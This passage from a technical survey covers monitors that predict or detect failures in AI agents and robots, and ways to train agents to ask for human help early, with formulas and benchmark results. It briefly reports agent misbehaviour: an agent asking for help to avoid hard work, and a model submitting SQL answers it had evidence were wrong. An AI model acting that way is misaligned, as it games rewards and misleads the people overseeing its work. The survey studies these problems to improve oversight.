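
The usual way to train a monitor on outcomes gives every prefix of a failed run the label "failed", as PrefixGuard does with an unlimited horizon. Baidya and colleagues added a model that learns which turns carry the evidence, although nobody labels individual turns. For each turn *k*, it produces a risk score *s*ₖ between 0 and 1 and a weight *π*ₖ. The weights in a run add up to 1, and the prediction for the whole run is

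*r* = *π*₁*s*₁ + *π*₂*s*₂ + … + *π*ₜ*s*ₜ, where *t* is the last turn.

To predict a failure correctly, the model has to put its weight on turns with high risk scores. If it puts weight on turns that are equally common in successful runs, it wrongly predicts that those runs will fail. Training therefore moves the weight towards turns that occur mainly in failed runs.

The weights depend on the complete run, which a live monitor doesn't have. The researchers therefore trained another network to estimate each turn's weight from the prefix alone. The monitor multiplies this estimate by the turn's risk score, keeps the ten largest results so far and combines them with an ordinary prediction from the prefix.

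The next table gives the best accuracy each version reached with a simple alarm threshold, regardless of how late the alarms came.

| Type of run | Ordinary prediction | Combined | Evidence from turns only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 70% | 81% | 89% |
| Booking appointments | 69% | 80% | 81% |
| Persuading people to donate | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| AppWorld | 75% | 77% | 79% |
| ALFWorld | 93% | 95% | 96% |

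The version that used only evidence from turns was the most accurate everywhere, but it raised alarms late. On a measure that rewards both accuracy and earliness, it scored 0.118 on the booking dialogues, compared with 0.511 for the combined version.

### One setting for accuracy and earliness

A monitor's risk estimate still has to become a decision to warn now or wait. Baidya and colleagues trained a policy for this, called α-STOP, which tries to maximise

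α × reward for a correct prediction − (1 − α) × cost of delay.

The policy waits for more evidence when α is close to 1 and warns sooner when α is low. It received α as an input during training, so an operator can change it later without retraining. The policy began by imitating a simple threshold and then improved by trial and error. Besides α, it uses the current risk, the evidence from individual turns, the time elapsed and the content of the run.

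Raising α almost always delayed the alarms. α-STOP had a better combined score for accuracy and earliness than the other methods on all five datasets. Its best accuracy on customer support was 87%, compared with 81% for the simple threshold.

However, an operator can't set α directly to a warning time such as 12 minutes. They would have to try several values on past runs, measure how much warning each one gives, and choose among them. The training objective also treats a missed failure and a false alarm as equally bad, which is wrong for a task that might delete a database. No one acted on the alarms in these experiments, so the results don't show how many runs an earlier warning would have saved.

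A large language model that reads every prefix and estimates the chance of failure is a reasonable alternative. Baidya and colleagues tuned one's instructions and calibrated its estimates, and it reached 97% accuracy on ALFWorld, slightly better than α-STOP. Huang and colleagues used one without such tuning, and it did far worse than PrefixGuard. Each GPT-5.2 decision cost one to three cents and took about three to four seconds, a delay that is acceptable for an office task but far too long for a moving robot.

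### Signals from inside a robot's controller

*SAFE* (2025) introduced a monitor for robots controlled by vision-language-action models. It feeds the model's last-layer activations to a small network that produces a failure score. The design is based on the observation that activations from failing runs cluster together, even across different tasks. In one example, the activations entered this "failure zone" when the robot dropped a pot.

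The network was trained on the outcomes of whole runs and tested on tasks it had not seen. In simulation, the better of two versions reached an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. Measures of the model's uncertainty about its own output scored only 0.54 to 0.62. The monitor adds less than a millisecond per decision, which is fast enough for a moving arm.

Dubey mentions research on language-model agents in which probes, small classifiers applied to a model's activations, predict eventual failure from the first round of a run. He accepts that probes warn earlier than logs can, but only someone with access to the model's weights can use them. A warning in the first round probably reflects how hard the task is for that agent, since little has had time to go wrong. Such a warning would be most useful for deciding who should do the task.

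*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that learns only from successful runs. It raises an alarm when the robot's surroundings look unfamiliar and its planned movements are uncertain at the same time.

To measure unfamiliarity, FIPER gives the same camera input to two networks. One has random, fixed weights, and the other has learned to reproduce its output on successful runs. Their outputs match for familiar scenes and differ for new ones. To measure uncertainty, FIPER has the controller generate many possible movements for the same moment and calculates how scattered they are. It uses entropy because variance would be high even when a robot simply has two good plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. Entropy stays low if the plans form a few tight groups. FIPER adds up both measures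 over a short window so that one odd image doesn't set off an alarm.

Requiring both signals prevents many false alarms, but the warnings come later. Across five tasks, FIPER caught 91% of failures and raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. In failed runs, its alarms came on average 30% of the way through the maximum episode length. With the same type of threshold, an alarm on either signal caught every failure after 2% of the episode, but raised false alarms in 95% of successful runs. Even 35% would be too many for a person to answer, though a robot could respond to such alarms by slowing down.

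### Predicting a failure and detecting one that has begun

An alarm 30% of the way through an episode may still come after the robot has dropped the object. Römer and colleagues measured time from the start of the episode, so their result doesn't show that FIPER warned before the failure began. To find out, researchers have to mark the *onset*, the moment the episode starts to go wrong.

Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, did this frame by frame for 1,500 simulated robot runs. They argue that training on whole-run outcomes, as SAFE does, blurs the onset of failure because the monitor learns to treat normal movements early in a failed run as signs of failure. Their monitor first learns from rough clues, such as frozen movements or successive plans that contradict each other. People then mark the onset in the runs where its predictions are least certain.

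On new tasks, this raised the AUROC for judging individual moments above that of the better version of SAFE, from 0.77 to 0.91 with one robot controller and from 0.82 to 0.86 with another. With a third, OpenVLA, SAFE remained slightly ahead, at 0.68 against 0.67. At its most accurate setting, FailureSpot's average alarm came before the average onset. That is encouraging, but a few very early alarms could produce the same average even if many others were late.

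Ma and colleagues call monitors like these proactive because they score a movement before the robot makes it. The robot may move only a fraction of a second later, which leaves enough time for an automatic stop but not for a person to take over.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built to detect failures after onset. It breaks the controller's activations into features that match simple facts, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper about to close". With one controller in simulation, it caught 99% of failures, typically 10 steps after onset. A monitor that used the raw activations caught 95%, typically after 25 steps, and raised twice as many false alarms.

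With OpenVLA, 7 to 21% of the alarms from a combined version came before the failure began, compared with 29 to 38% for raw activations on two of the three sets of tasks. Ahmed and colleagues consider the lower figure a strength because it suggests that their monitor responds to the failure itself rather than to incidental differences between runs. But some of the early alarms may have been responses to real signs of trouble, so someone who needs early warnings would want to know how many were justified.

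In another test, a physical robot had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. The best version of the detector caught 8 of 11 failures, with one false alarm. Its alarms came a median of two seconds before the human operator stopped the arm. The operator usually stopped it about two seconds after a failure began, so the alarms came roughly when the failures started. Two extra seconds help someone who is already watching with a hand on the stop button, but a driver reading a newspaper would need more warning.

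Whether detection is enough depends on how long a failure takes to unfold. Dubey tested his monitor on another research group's agent runs, which included 771 failures. In 61% of them, the run ended within three steps of the failure's onset, and the monitor caught none of these when false alarms were limited to 5%. It caught about half of the failures that left nine or more steps, but there were only 53 of those. When a run ends within three steps, even an immediate alarm leaves too little time for a supervisor who needs several minutes to respond, unless the agent stops and waits before its next irreversible action.

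## Training an agent to ask for help early

If training scores late warnings as highly as early ones, a monitor or agent will learn to give late warnings, as with the car that predicts its own disengagements. To get earlier warnings, a designer has to change the labels on past runs or the rewards for asking for help.

### Leaving out the time just before a failure

In *Two Birds with One Network*, Aggarwal, Atan and colleagues (2018) faced this problem with machines. They wanted to predict failures of aircraft engines and hard disks from sensor readings, early enough for someone to schedule maintenance. They removed the readings from a *filter window* just before each failure. They labeled readings from the *evidence window*, which came just before the filter window, as "failure", and all earlier readings as "no failure". For hard disks, the filter window was four days and the evidence window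 was 12, so the readings labeled "failure" came from 4 to 16 days before the disk failed.

With the final four days removed, the model can't use a burst of errors on the last day, so it can improve only by finding signs that appear at least four days ahead.

The same labels suit handoffs if the designer counts back from the last useful moment instead of the failure. Let *L* be the last useful moment of a failing run, *ℓ* the required lead time and *e* the length of the evidence window. The label at time *t* is then

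1 if *ℓ* ≤ *L* − *t* ≤ *ℓ* + *e*, and 0 if *L* − *t* > *ℓ* + *e*,

and training skips everything after *L* − *ℓ*. Every step of a successful run gets 0. In the database example, *L* is minute 40 and a 95% chance of rescue requires 12 minutes. With an evidence window of ten minutes, minutes 18 to 28 get the label 1 and training ignores the rest of the run. For the car, an engineer could leave out the last nine seconds, slightly more than the average time budget, and label the ten seconds before that.

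The length of the evidence window is hard to choose. With too short a window, the monitor has few positive examples and is trained to treat a useful warning at minute 10 as a mistake, while too long a window includes times when nothing had gone wrong yet. Aggarwal and colleagues set the filter window using knowledge of the machines and tuned the evidence window on the data. A designer who knows when the decisive error happened can start the positive labels there.

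Shifting the labels can't help a monitor detect a failure that has no early signs. On a measure where a perfect predictor scores 1, the best model in the 2018 paper scored between 0.38 and 0.79 on four engine datasets but only 0.26 on hard disks, which usually deteriorate suddenly. If a faulty copy leaves no trace until minute 35, a monitor trained on minutes 18 to 28 can only learn which migrations tend to go wrong.

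The trained monitor will still process the last 12 minutes of real runs and may raise an alarm during them. Such an alarm can trigger an automatic stop, but a test of the monitor shouldn't count it as a timely request for human help.

### Penalising the steps before an intervention

A designer who has no labelled failures can learn from the moments when people stepped in. In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) did this with a robot arm that inserts pegs, fits a lid and routes cables. The arm starts with a fixed controller trained to imitate 20 human demonstrations, and a second network learns to correct the arm's movements. A human operator watches and takes over when a movement looks likely to cause a failure or damage.

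The robot normally gets a reward only at the end, 10 for success and −2 for failure. Res-HIL adds a small penalty to the last few actions before the operator took over. If *t* is the last action before the intervention, the reward for the action *i* steps earlier becomes

new reward = old reward − 0.05 × 0.6^*i*, for *i* = 0, 1 and 2.

The last action therefore loses 0.05, the one before it 0.03 and the one before that 0.018. The penalty is smaller for earlier actions because they are less certain to have contributed to the problem. It applies only to the first two interventions in an attempt, so that the penalties can't add up to more than the reward for success.

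On the easier peg task, the full method reached 100% success after eight minutes of training. Without the penalty, the robot reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed regular help. Iavorskaia and colleagues tested this on only one task.

Res-HIL teaches the robot to need less help, but the robot never asks for it. A designer could adapt the idea by penalising the agent for not asking earlier whenever a person has to step in unasked. The penalty would have to reach much further back than Res-HIL's three actions, which cover less than half a second. That suits an operator with a hand on the controls, but if a supervisor takes six minutes to notice and act, the agent should have asked long before the last half second.

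Simply lengthening the window works badly. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) studied what robots learn from people who step in late. A robot that veers off its path and gets help just before it hits a tree learns to avoid trees, but may not learn to stay on the path. They trained simulated humanoid robots on equally large sets of corrections. The robots' average reward was 4,165 with prompt interventions, 3,714 with a medium delay and 3,343 with a long one.

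The researchers also tried marking all 30 steps before an intervention as bad, but this worked poorly. They think such a window mixes good and bad actions, which training shouldn't penalise equally. Their own method asks the expert to rate each intervention on a four-point scale, from a response to a minor mistake (1) to one that came too late to prevent a crash (4). It then compares stretches of driving. If the expert was at least as tolerant of mistakes during a stretch that led to an intervention as during one that didn't, the stretch that led to the intervention must have been worse. From many such comparisons, a network learns how much each action contributed.

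On a simulated motorway with human experts, cars trained this way crashed or left the road in 34% of runs. The rate was 85% for cars that only copied the experts' corrections, and 100% for an earlier method that treats the steps before an intervention as bad. The advantage was smaller on a roundabout, where the three rates were 24%, 36% and 30%. The ratings also have to be reasonably accurate, because rough ones raised the motorway rate to 58%. An organisation that logs when supervisors open and act on requests could estimate part of this delay without asking anyone.

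### HiL-Bench and rewards for good questions

Labels and penalties teach an agent when trouble is coming, but it also has to learn which problems need a person. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries. Annotators took tasks that models could already solve and hid or muddled three to five pieces of information in each. Of the resulting 1,131 *blockers*, 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. One query, for example, has to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick".

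The agent can't find or guess the answers, and it can't complete a task until it has resolved every blocker. It has a tool for asking a human questions, with the language model Llama 3.3 70B playing the human. If a question targets one of the blockers, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it replies that the question is irrelevant.

Trinh and colleagues score the questions by *Ask-F1*. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that were relevant, and recall is the share of blockers it asked about. Then

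Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, which gives it an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

The table gives the main results. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

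| Tasks | Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| SQL | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| SQL | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| SQL | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
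| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Success falls so far partly because the agent has to find every blocker. If it has an independent 60% chance of finding each of four blockers, it finds all four in 13% of attempts. Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts is 34%, close to what Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on SQL. Newer models did better on software. GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the software tasks and 27% of the SQL tasks, and models released since then may have improved further.

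An agent can't ask many of these questions at the very start. When Claude Opus 4.6 could see only the SQL task description and not the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. To ask early, the agent therefore has to explore first, for example by reading the database's structure before it writes any of the query.

### What the training reward encouraged

To test whether training can improve an agent's questions, Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They rewarded the agent only for its questions, not for completing the task. It received 0.3 for each relevant question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each run, it also received the share of blockers it had asked about, so asking about three of four added 0.75.

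The researchers trained one version of the model on 120 SQL tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested them on 30 new tasks of each kind. Precision, recall and the share of solved tasks all rose. Training on either kind of task also improved the questions on the other kind, though by less. The paper shows the improvements in a chart without stating their size, and with 30 test tasks, a single task changes the success rate by over three percentage points. Still, the transfer suggests that the model learned something more general than which SQL details tend to be missing.

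The reward is generous towards speculative questions. In a task with four blockers, a new relevant question earns 0.3 plus a quarter of a point at the end, or 0.55 in total, while a miss costs 0.1. If *p* is the chance that a question hits a new blocker, asking pays when

0.55*p* > 0.1 × (1 − *p*),

which means whenever *p* is above about 15%. An agent could gain reward while wasting more than five questions for each useful one. Precision rose in the experiment, so the trained model evidently didn't go that far, but a designer whose supervisors need six minutes per question should charge much more for a miss.

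Neither the reward nor Ask-F1 depends on timing. The simulated human answers at once, so the agent never has to wait while a problem gets worse. A question at step 3 gets the same credit as the same question at step 60, after the agent has based all its work on a wrong assumption. Ask-F1 would give full credit for a question about the task's goal asked 90% of the way through a run, although Gulati and colleagues found that an answer that late no longer helped in the short tasks they tested.

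### Training on both sides of the decisive error

In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that watches teams of language-model agents and decides after every step whether to let them continue or raise an alarm. An alarm halts the run and identifies the decisive error and the agent responsible.

The researchers trained the monitor on about 2,300 runs in mathematics, coding and general assistant tasks. Some of the failures occurred naturally, and for these, several language-model judges had to agree on the decisive error. For others, the researchers inserted a mistake at a known step of a successful run, let the agents carry on, and kept the run if it then failed.

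In the first stage, the monitor is trained on two prefixes of each failed run. The right verdict is "continue" for the prefix that ends just before the decisive error, and an alarm for the one that includes it. Because the two differ by a single step, the monitor can tell them apart only by learning what makes that step a mistake. Training raises the probability of the right verdict relative to wrong verdicts that the untrained model produced.

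In the second stage, the monitor writes several verdicts for the same prefix, and reinforcement learning favours those with the highest reward. A correct "safe" earns 1. Calling a safe prefix unsafe, or an unsafe one safe, costs 1. A correct alarm earns a weighted sum of two scores, one for naming the responsible agent and one for naming the step. If the decisive error is at step *k* and the monitor names step *j*, the score for the step is

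exp(−(*j* − *k*)² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for an exact match and falls off smoothly on both sides. A verdict in the wrong format earns a penalty and nothing else.

The researchers used two stages because, they report, training with the second stage's reward alone collapsed and the monitor answered "safe" every time. They attribute this to sparse rewards. An untrained model rarely names the right step and agent, so it seldom learns what a good alarm looks like, whereas "safe" earns the full reward on every sound prefix. But the collapse can't be inevitable, because in their own comparison the second stage alone raised the score for exact alarms from 21.1 to 50.4 out of 100, and a monitor that always answered "safe" would have scored zero. The first stage alone reached 35.6, and both together reached 66.4. Adding the first stage helped most on the general assistant tasks, where it raised the score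 from 19.0 to 48.7.

The finished monitor, a model with seven billion parameters, located the error exactly in 59.5% of failing runs and raised false alarms in 2.4% of safe ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of the larger models tested, located the error exactly in 54.0% of failing runs but raised false alarms in 43.2% of safe ones.

An alarm at the decisive error is ideal if the system can halt before its next step. If outside events continue after the halt, the supervisor has only the time between the error and the last moment when stepping in would help. In the database example, an agent that makes its decisive error at minute 5 leaves the supervisor 35 minutes, and one that makes it at minute 38 leaves two. The reward doesn't account for this difference. It also penalizes the monitor for warning at minute 37, even if the agent was already heading toward the error, because the run still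 counts as safe then.

Moving the pairs earlier would help with only some failures. In a run with an inserted mistake, the steps before the mistake come from a run that succeeded, so they contain no sign of the coming failure. If a designer labelled them as dangerous, the monitor would be trained on the same steps with opposite labels. Natural failures may contain earlier signs, such as growing confusion about the task, and are better for teaching early warnings.

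### Rewarding help that turns out to be useful

An agent can also learn from what happened after its earlier requests for help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to alert its operator when it needs a new route while exploring unknown terrain. The training data came from 134 simulated missions. At each moment, the robot gains one point if it has explored new ground and loses one if it hasn't. It gains 6 to 11 points for an alert that leads to help and then to progress, depending on how much ground it covers afterwards. If the help achieves nothing, the robot loses a point. If nobody answers the alert, the robot loses a point if it gets going by itself and gains one if it stays stuck.

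The network also learns to predict how well the robot would do alone and with help. Its alerts came mostly when it predicted little progress without help and a good result with it.

Twenty people then each supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions, while also checking the objects it had detected. In one session, the robot sent no alerts. In another, it followed a fixed rule and sent an alert when it had hardly moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

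| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot recovered in 11 seconds on average with learned alerts and 14 with the fixed rule, but this difference could be due to chance. These are good results for a policy trained entirely in simulation. They don't show that the robot asks for help early enough for a slow operator, since the participants were at the screen and a stuck robot loses only time. The simulated users answered immediately, which Jiang and colleagues list as a limitation.

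Few training methods directly reward acting early. *ProActor* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to follow customer support and mortgage advice conversations and propose software actions before anyone asks for them. A language model that had read the whole conversation marked the range of turns in which each action would be appropriate. The timing score is the share of proposed actions that come by the end of this range, so an action proposed far too early still counts as timely. Actions that are never appropriate receive a separate penalty.

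One version of the reward changes during training. In the first third, it gives 80% of the weight to choosing the right actions and 20% to timing. In the middle third, it raises the weight on timing to 30% and adds a small penalty for false triggers. In the last third, it drops the timing reward and increases that penalty. On customer support, this training raised the timing score by 30% but more than tripled the false trigger rate, to 11%. On mortgage advice, it cut the false trigger rate by 77% but lowered the timing score by 32%. These conversations involve no handoffs, but a reward for asking before a deadline could easily have the same effect.

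### A reward that includes the person's delay

Unlike these rewards, the following one depends on how long a person takes to respond. It combines the parts above, and there seem to be no published tests of it.

When the agent sends a request at time *w*, the training program draws a response time *T* at random from the organisation's log of real response times, measured from the request to the end of the repair. The agent can't see *T*. The simulation keeps running, so scheduled programs still run and the agent can do other work. The simulated supervisor makes the correction at time *w* + *T*, and the correction works only if it comes before the last useful moment *L*. The agent earns a reward *V* if the run ends well and loses *c* for each request.

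In a run that would fail without help, a single request at time *w* then has an expected reward of

*V* · *F*(*L* − *w*) − *c*,

where *F*(*t*) is again the share of responses finished within *t*. In a run that would have succeeded anyway, the request simply costs *c*.

To illustrate the effect of the delay with invented numbers, suppose five of every 100 migrations are faulty, a rescued database is worth 100 points and each request for help deducts 2. By minute 28, the agent's checks have flagged all five faulty migrations and ten sound ones. By minute 34, further checks have cleared eight of the sound ones.

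| The agent asks at | Requests | Total reward if help is instant | Total reward with measured delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 28 | 15 | 500 − 30 = 470 | 475 − 30 = 445 |
| Minute 34 | 7 | 500 − 14 = 486 | 250 − 14 = 236 |

An agent trained with a simulated human who responds instantly learns to wait until minute 34 to ask for help, because waiting avoids eight unnecessary requests. With real supervisors, who take time to respond, waiting that long would lose half of the faulty databases. When the simulation includes response delays, the same agent learns to ask at minute 28.

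If the designer can rerun the task, nobody needs to label *L*, because the rerun shows whether the late correction rescues the run. With recorded runs, the designer needs the label but can use *F*(*L* − *w*) directly instead of drawing a random time. This gives the same average reward with less noise.

The response times used in training have to include requests that nobody answered. They should also depend on how often the agents ask, because every extra question lengthens the queue. An agent trained on a fixed list of response times would never learn that asking more often slows the replies. Simulating the queue solves this problem.

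Because the reward depends on the outcome, an agent could also learn to make more time. For example, it might run the checks before copying the less important tables, or ask to postpone the deletion. A designer should check that it doesn't instead learn to put off every risky step indefinitely.

*Timing the Message* (Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues, 2025) seems to be the closest published work. They trained an assistant to give spoken warnings to a simulated pilot landing a spacecraft and a simulated driver on a motorway. Each word takes about 0.3 seconds to say. The person understands the instruction partway through the sentence, reacts after a further delay, and then follows it for a while, all while the spacecraft or car keeps moving.

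| The assistant's training assumed | Pilot succeeded | Driver succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Instant messages and reactions | 22% | 28% |
| Time to speak, but instant reactions | 94% | 87% |
| Time to speak and time to react | 97% | 93% |

Most of the gain came from allowing for the time it takes to say the message. In a harder version of the landing task, the assistant that allowed for both delays began with short alerts and gave longer explanations once the spacecraft was out of danger.

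This experiment supports the general idea of including delays in training, but it doesn't test a handoff, because the person is in control from the start. Both the person and the reaction times are simulated. The delays last fractions of a second, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a supervisor who takes 12 minutes to respond.

### How training can go wrong

An agent that has learned to ask constantly is easy to spot by counting its requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per SQL task in HiL-Bench, and about two thirds of them were irrelevant. In deployment there is no list of blockers to compare the questions with, but an organisation can log the share of requests after which the supervisor changed anything. If that share falls while the number of requests rises, the penalty for asking is too low. A cluster of requests at the beginning of runs, before the agent has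 looked at anything, is another sign of excessive asking.

Asking for help to avoid hard work is harder to detect, because the run often ends well. HiL-Bench can't reveal it, since every blocker needs a human and the human's answer supplies only the missing detail. In a real office, a helpful supervisor may fix the whole problem, so the agent earns its reward for success without doing the work. GPT-5.6 Terra's premature requests for help in Chen and colleagues' tests may be an example. To check for this habit, a designer can include hard tasks that the agent can solve alone and see whether it asks for help more often on those.

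Replaying runs shows more directly whether an agent needed help. Jiang and colleagues took 40 moments from their simulated missions and continued each one both with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 m² more on average with help, so it did something with help that it couldn't do alone. If an agent's runs end equally well both ways, it didn't need to ask. A designer can discourage these unnecessary requests by giving them an extra penalty in training.

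An agent that never asks for help can appear to perform well. If five runs in a hundred fail, it makes the right choice in 95% of runs and has a false-alarm rate of zero. Its recall is also zero, so designers need to watch both recall and the false-alarm rate during training. GPT-5.3-Codex came close to this on SQL, with one question per task and a recall of 14%. Some agents detect the problem but still don't ask. Claude Opus 4.6 had the question tool available but submitted SQL answers despite explicit evidence that they were wrong. This happened in 8 of 20 failures in which it had pursued the wrong goal or invented information. Better detection won't help such an agent much, so training has to reward acting on what it detects.

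Agents can also learn habits that suit only the simulated human. HiL-Bench's tool answers at most one blocker per question, even if the question covers several, so training on it teaches the agent to ask about one thing at a time. This causes no delay when answers are instant, but an agent trained this way would also send real supervisors a string of short questions where a colleague would send one list. If each answer takes an hour on average, four questions asked in turn mean four hours of waiting, while a single message with all four might need only one.

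An agent's learned timing can fail abruptly when people take longer to react. Hsu and colleagues trained their assistant with reaction delays that varied around two time steps, or about 0.6 seconds. The simulated pilot succeeded in at least 96% of landings when the delay was two steps or less, and in none when it was three. Even with an assistant trained for exactly three steps, the pilot succeeded in only 11%, so the task itself probably left too little time. Average results with typical delays did not show this drop. Designers can check for such failures before deployment by testing the agent with simulated people who are slower than any in training, who give wrong answers or who never reply.

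## Deciding when to raise the alarm

Waiting gives the monitor better evidence but leaves the supervisor less time to respond. The designer therefore has to choose how high the monitor's risk estimate must be before the system interrupts the supervisor, and whether that threshold should change as the deadline approaches. Mathematicians call this a *stopping problem*. At every step, the monitor either warns the supervisor or waits for more evidence.

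### Warning now or one step later

Let *p* be the estimated probability that a run will fail without help, *V* the loss from a failure, *c* the cost of interrupting the supervisor and *ℓ* the time left until the last useful moment. *F*(*ℓ*) is again the share of takeovers, including repair, finished within *ℓ*. On average, a warning now is worth

*p* · *V* · *F*(*ℓ*) − *c*.

If the monitor waits one step, the new evidence may clear the run and save an interruption. Let *a* be the probability that a warning still looks justified after that step, *p*′ the estimated risk in that case and *ℓ*′ the shorter time then left. Waiting is worth

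*a* · (*p*′ · *V* · *F*(*ℓ*′) − *c*),

so the monitor should warn now if

*V* · (*p* · *F*(*ℓ*) − *a* · *p*′ · *F*(*ℓ*′)) > (1 − *a*) · *c*.

The left side is the loss from failures that the later warning would no longer prevent. The right side is the benefit of avoiding interruptions that would have been unnecessary.

Suppose the penalty is 100 points for a failed database migration and 5 for an interruption. At minute 28, the monitor estimates a 20% risk of failure. By minute 34, a further check will either raise that estimate to 50%, with a probability of 40%, or lower it to zero, with a probability of 60%.

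| | With measured delays | If help were instant |
|---|---|---|
| Warn at minute 28 | 0.2 × 100 × 0.95 − 5 = 14 | 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15 |
| Wait for the check at minute 34 | 0.4 × (0.5 × 100 × 0.50 − 5) = 8 | 0.4 × (0.5 × 100 − 5) = 18 |

As with the training reward, assuming instant help makes waiting look better than it is.

Waiting makes sense only if the next step could change the decision. A flaky connection may recover on the next attempt, but a missing permission won't fix itself. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the escalation tool didn't make agents give up too soon on lasting obstacles. The share that stopped before having enough evidence was 1.34% without the tool and 0.85% with it. The premature requests described earlier came from temporary faults.

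The one-step comparison can fail when the useful evidence is several steps away. The exact solution works backwards from the deadline. If *W*(*t*) is the value of deciding as well as possible from step *t* onwards, then

*W*(*t*) = the larger of *p* · *V* · *F*(*ℓ*) − *c* and the average of *W*(*t* + 1),

with *W* = 0 after the deadline. When no more evidence is coming, a warning is worthwhile if *p* is above *c* / (*V* · *F*(*ℓ*)). In the example, that is 5.1% with 15 minutes left and 12.5% with five minutes left, since a warning that will probably come too late needs stronger evidence to justify the interruption. A single fixed threshold ignores this change.

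### The calculation for a hundred migrations

A designer can make the same comparison for a set of runs. Suppose 10 of 100 migrations will fail without help, and the monitor can warn at minute 25 or minute 35.

| | Minute 25 | Minute 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs flagged | 8 | 9 |
| Good runs flagged | 30 | 4 |
| Takeovers in time | 98% | 40% |
| Loss prevented | 8 × 100 × 0.98 = 784 | 9 × 100 × 0.40 = 360 |
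| Net benefit at 5 per interruption | 784 − 190 = 594 | 360 − 65 = 295 |
| Net benefit at 20 per interruption | 784 − 760 = 24 | 360 − 260 = 100 |

With a penalty of 5 points per interruption, the earlier warnings are worth twice as much as the later ones because the supervisor can still act on them. The later warnings are more accurate by the usual measures. They catch one more failure, and 69% of them are genuine, compared with 21% of the earlier ones. They become the better choice when the penalty exceeds about 17 points per interruption. The penalty includes the supervisor's lost work and the longer queue for other agents, so a designer should estimate it before tuning the monitor.

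The monitor can warn at different minutes in different runs. Suppose the runs flagged at minute 35 are the eight failing runs flagged at minute 25, four good runs that were also flagged then, and one new failing run. A second round of warnings then needs to cover only the new failing run, which adds 0.40 × 100 − 5 = 35 points.

### Letting the expert act now or at the next step

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, apply a similar comparison to medical treatment. A program recommends a treatment at each step and can defer to a clinician. For each step, their method estimates the patient's long-term outcome if the clinician chooses now and if the program chooses now. In both cases, it allows for further deferrals later. The program defers if

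P(value if the program acts < value if the clinician acts − *c*) > *τ*,

where *c* is the cost of a deferral and *τ* is the required level of confidence. Because nobody knows exactly how patients will respond, the method draws many plausible models of their responses from past data. The probability is the share of those models in which deferring now is better.

Joshi and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task in which the program's bad choices caused harm only later. Their method deferred in 51% of steps and scored 8.0, compared with 5.5 for the expert alone and −1.8 for the program alone. A version that considered only the immediate reward scored 5.6, even though it deferred at every step. In a diabetes simulator, where treatment takes effect quickly, the two versions scored almost the same, at 36.9 and 36.8. In one of two case studies based on HIV patients' records, the full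 method scored 14.8 and the immediate-reward version 9.7.

The "experts" in these tests were treatment rules that acted in the same step as the deferral. A step represented 15 minutes in the diabetes simulator and four to six months in the HIV data. A clinic can usually respond within four months, but a response within 15 minutes requires someone on call. To allow for slower help, a designer could calculate the expert's value assuming the program stays in charge until the expert is likely to arrive.

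### An agent that estimates its own chance of success

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats escalation as a stopping problem for a small language model that can pass a question to a larger one while it is still writing its answer. The small model keeps an estimate *b* of the probability that its finished answer will be correct. Each new token, a word or part of a word, provides a signal *e*, such as how uncertain the model was when choosing it. The estimate then changes by

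new log-odds of success = old log-odds + log(*f*₁(*e*) / *f*₀(*e*)),

where *f*₁ and *f*₀ describe how common that signal is in correct and incorrect answers.

Let *q* be the larger model's success rate, *k* the cost of each further token and *n* the number of tokens left. Escalating costs *c* + (1 − *q*)*V*, and finishing alone costs *nk* + (1 − *b*)*V*. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

*b* < *q* − *c*/*V* + *nk*/*V*.

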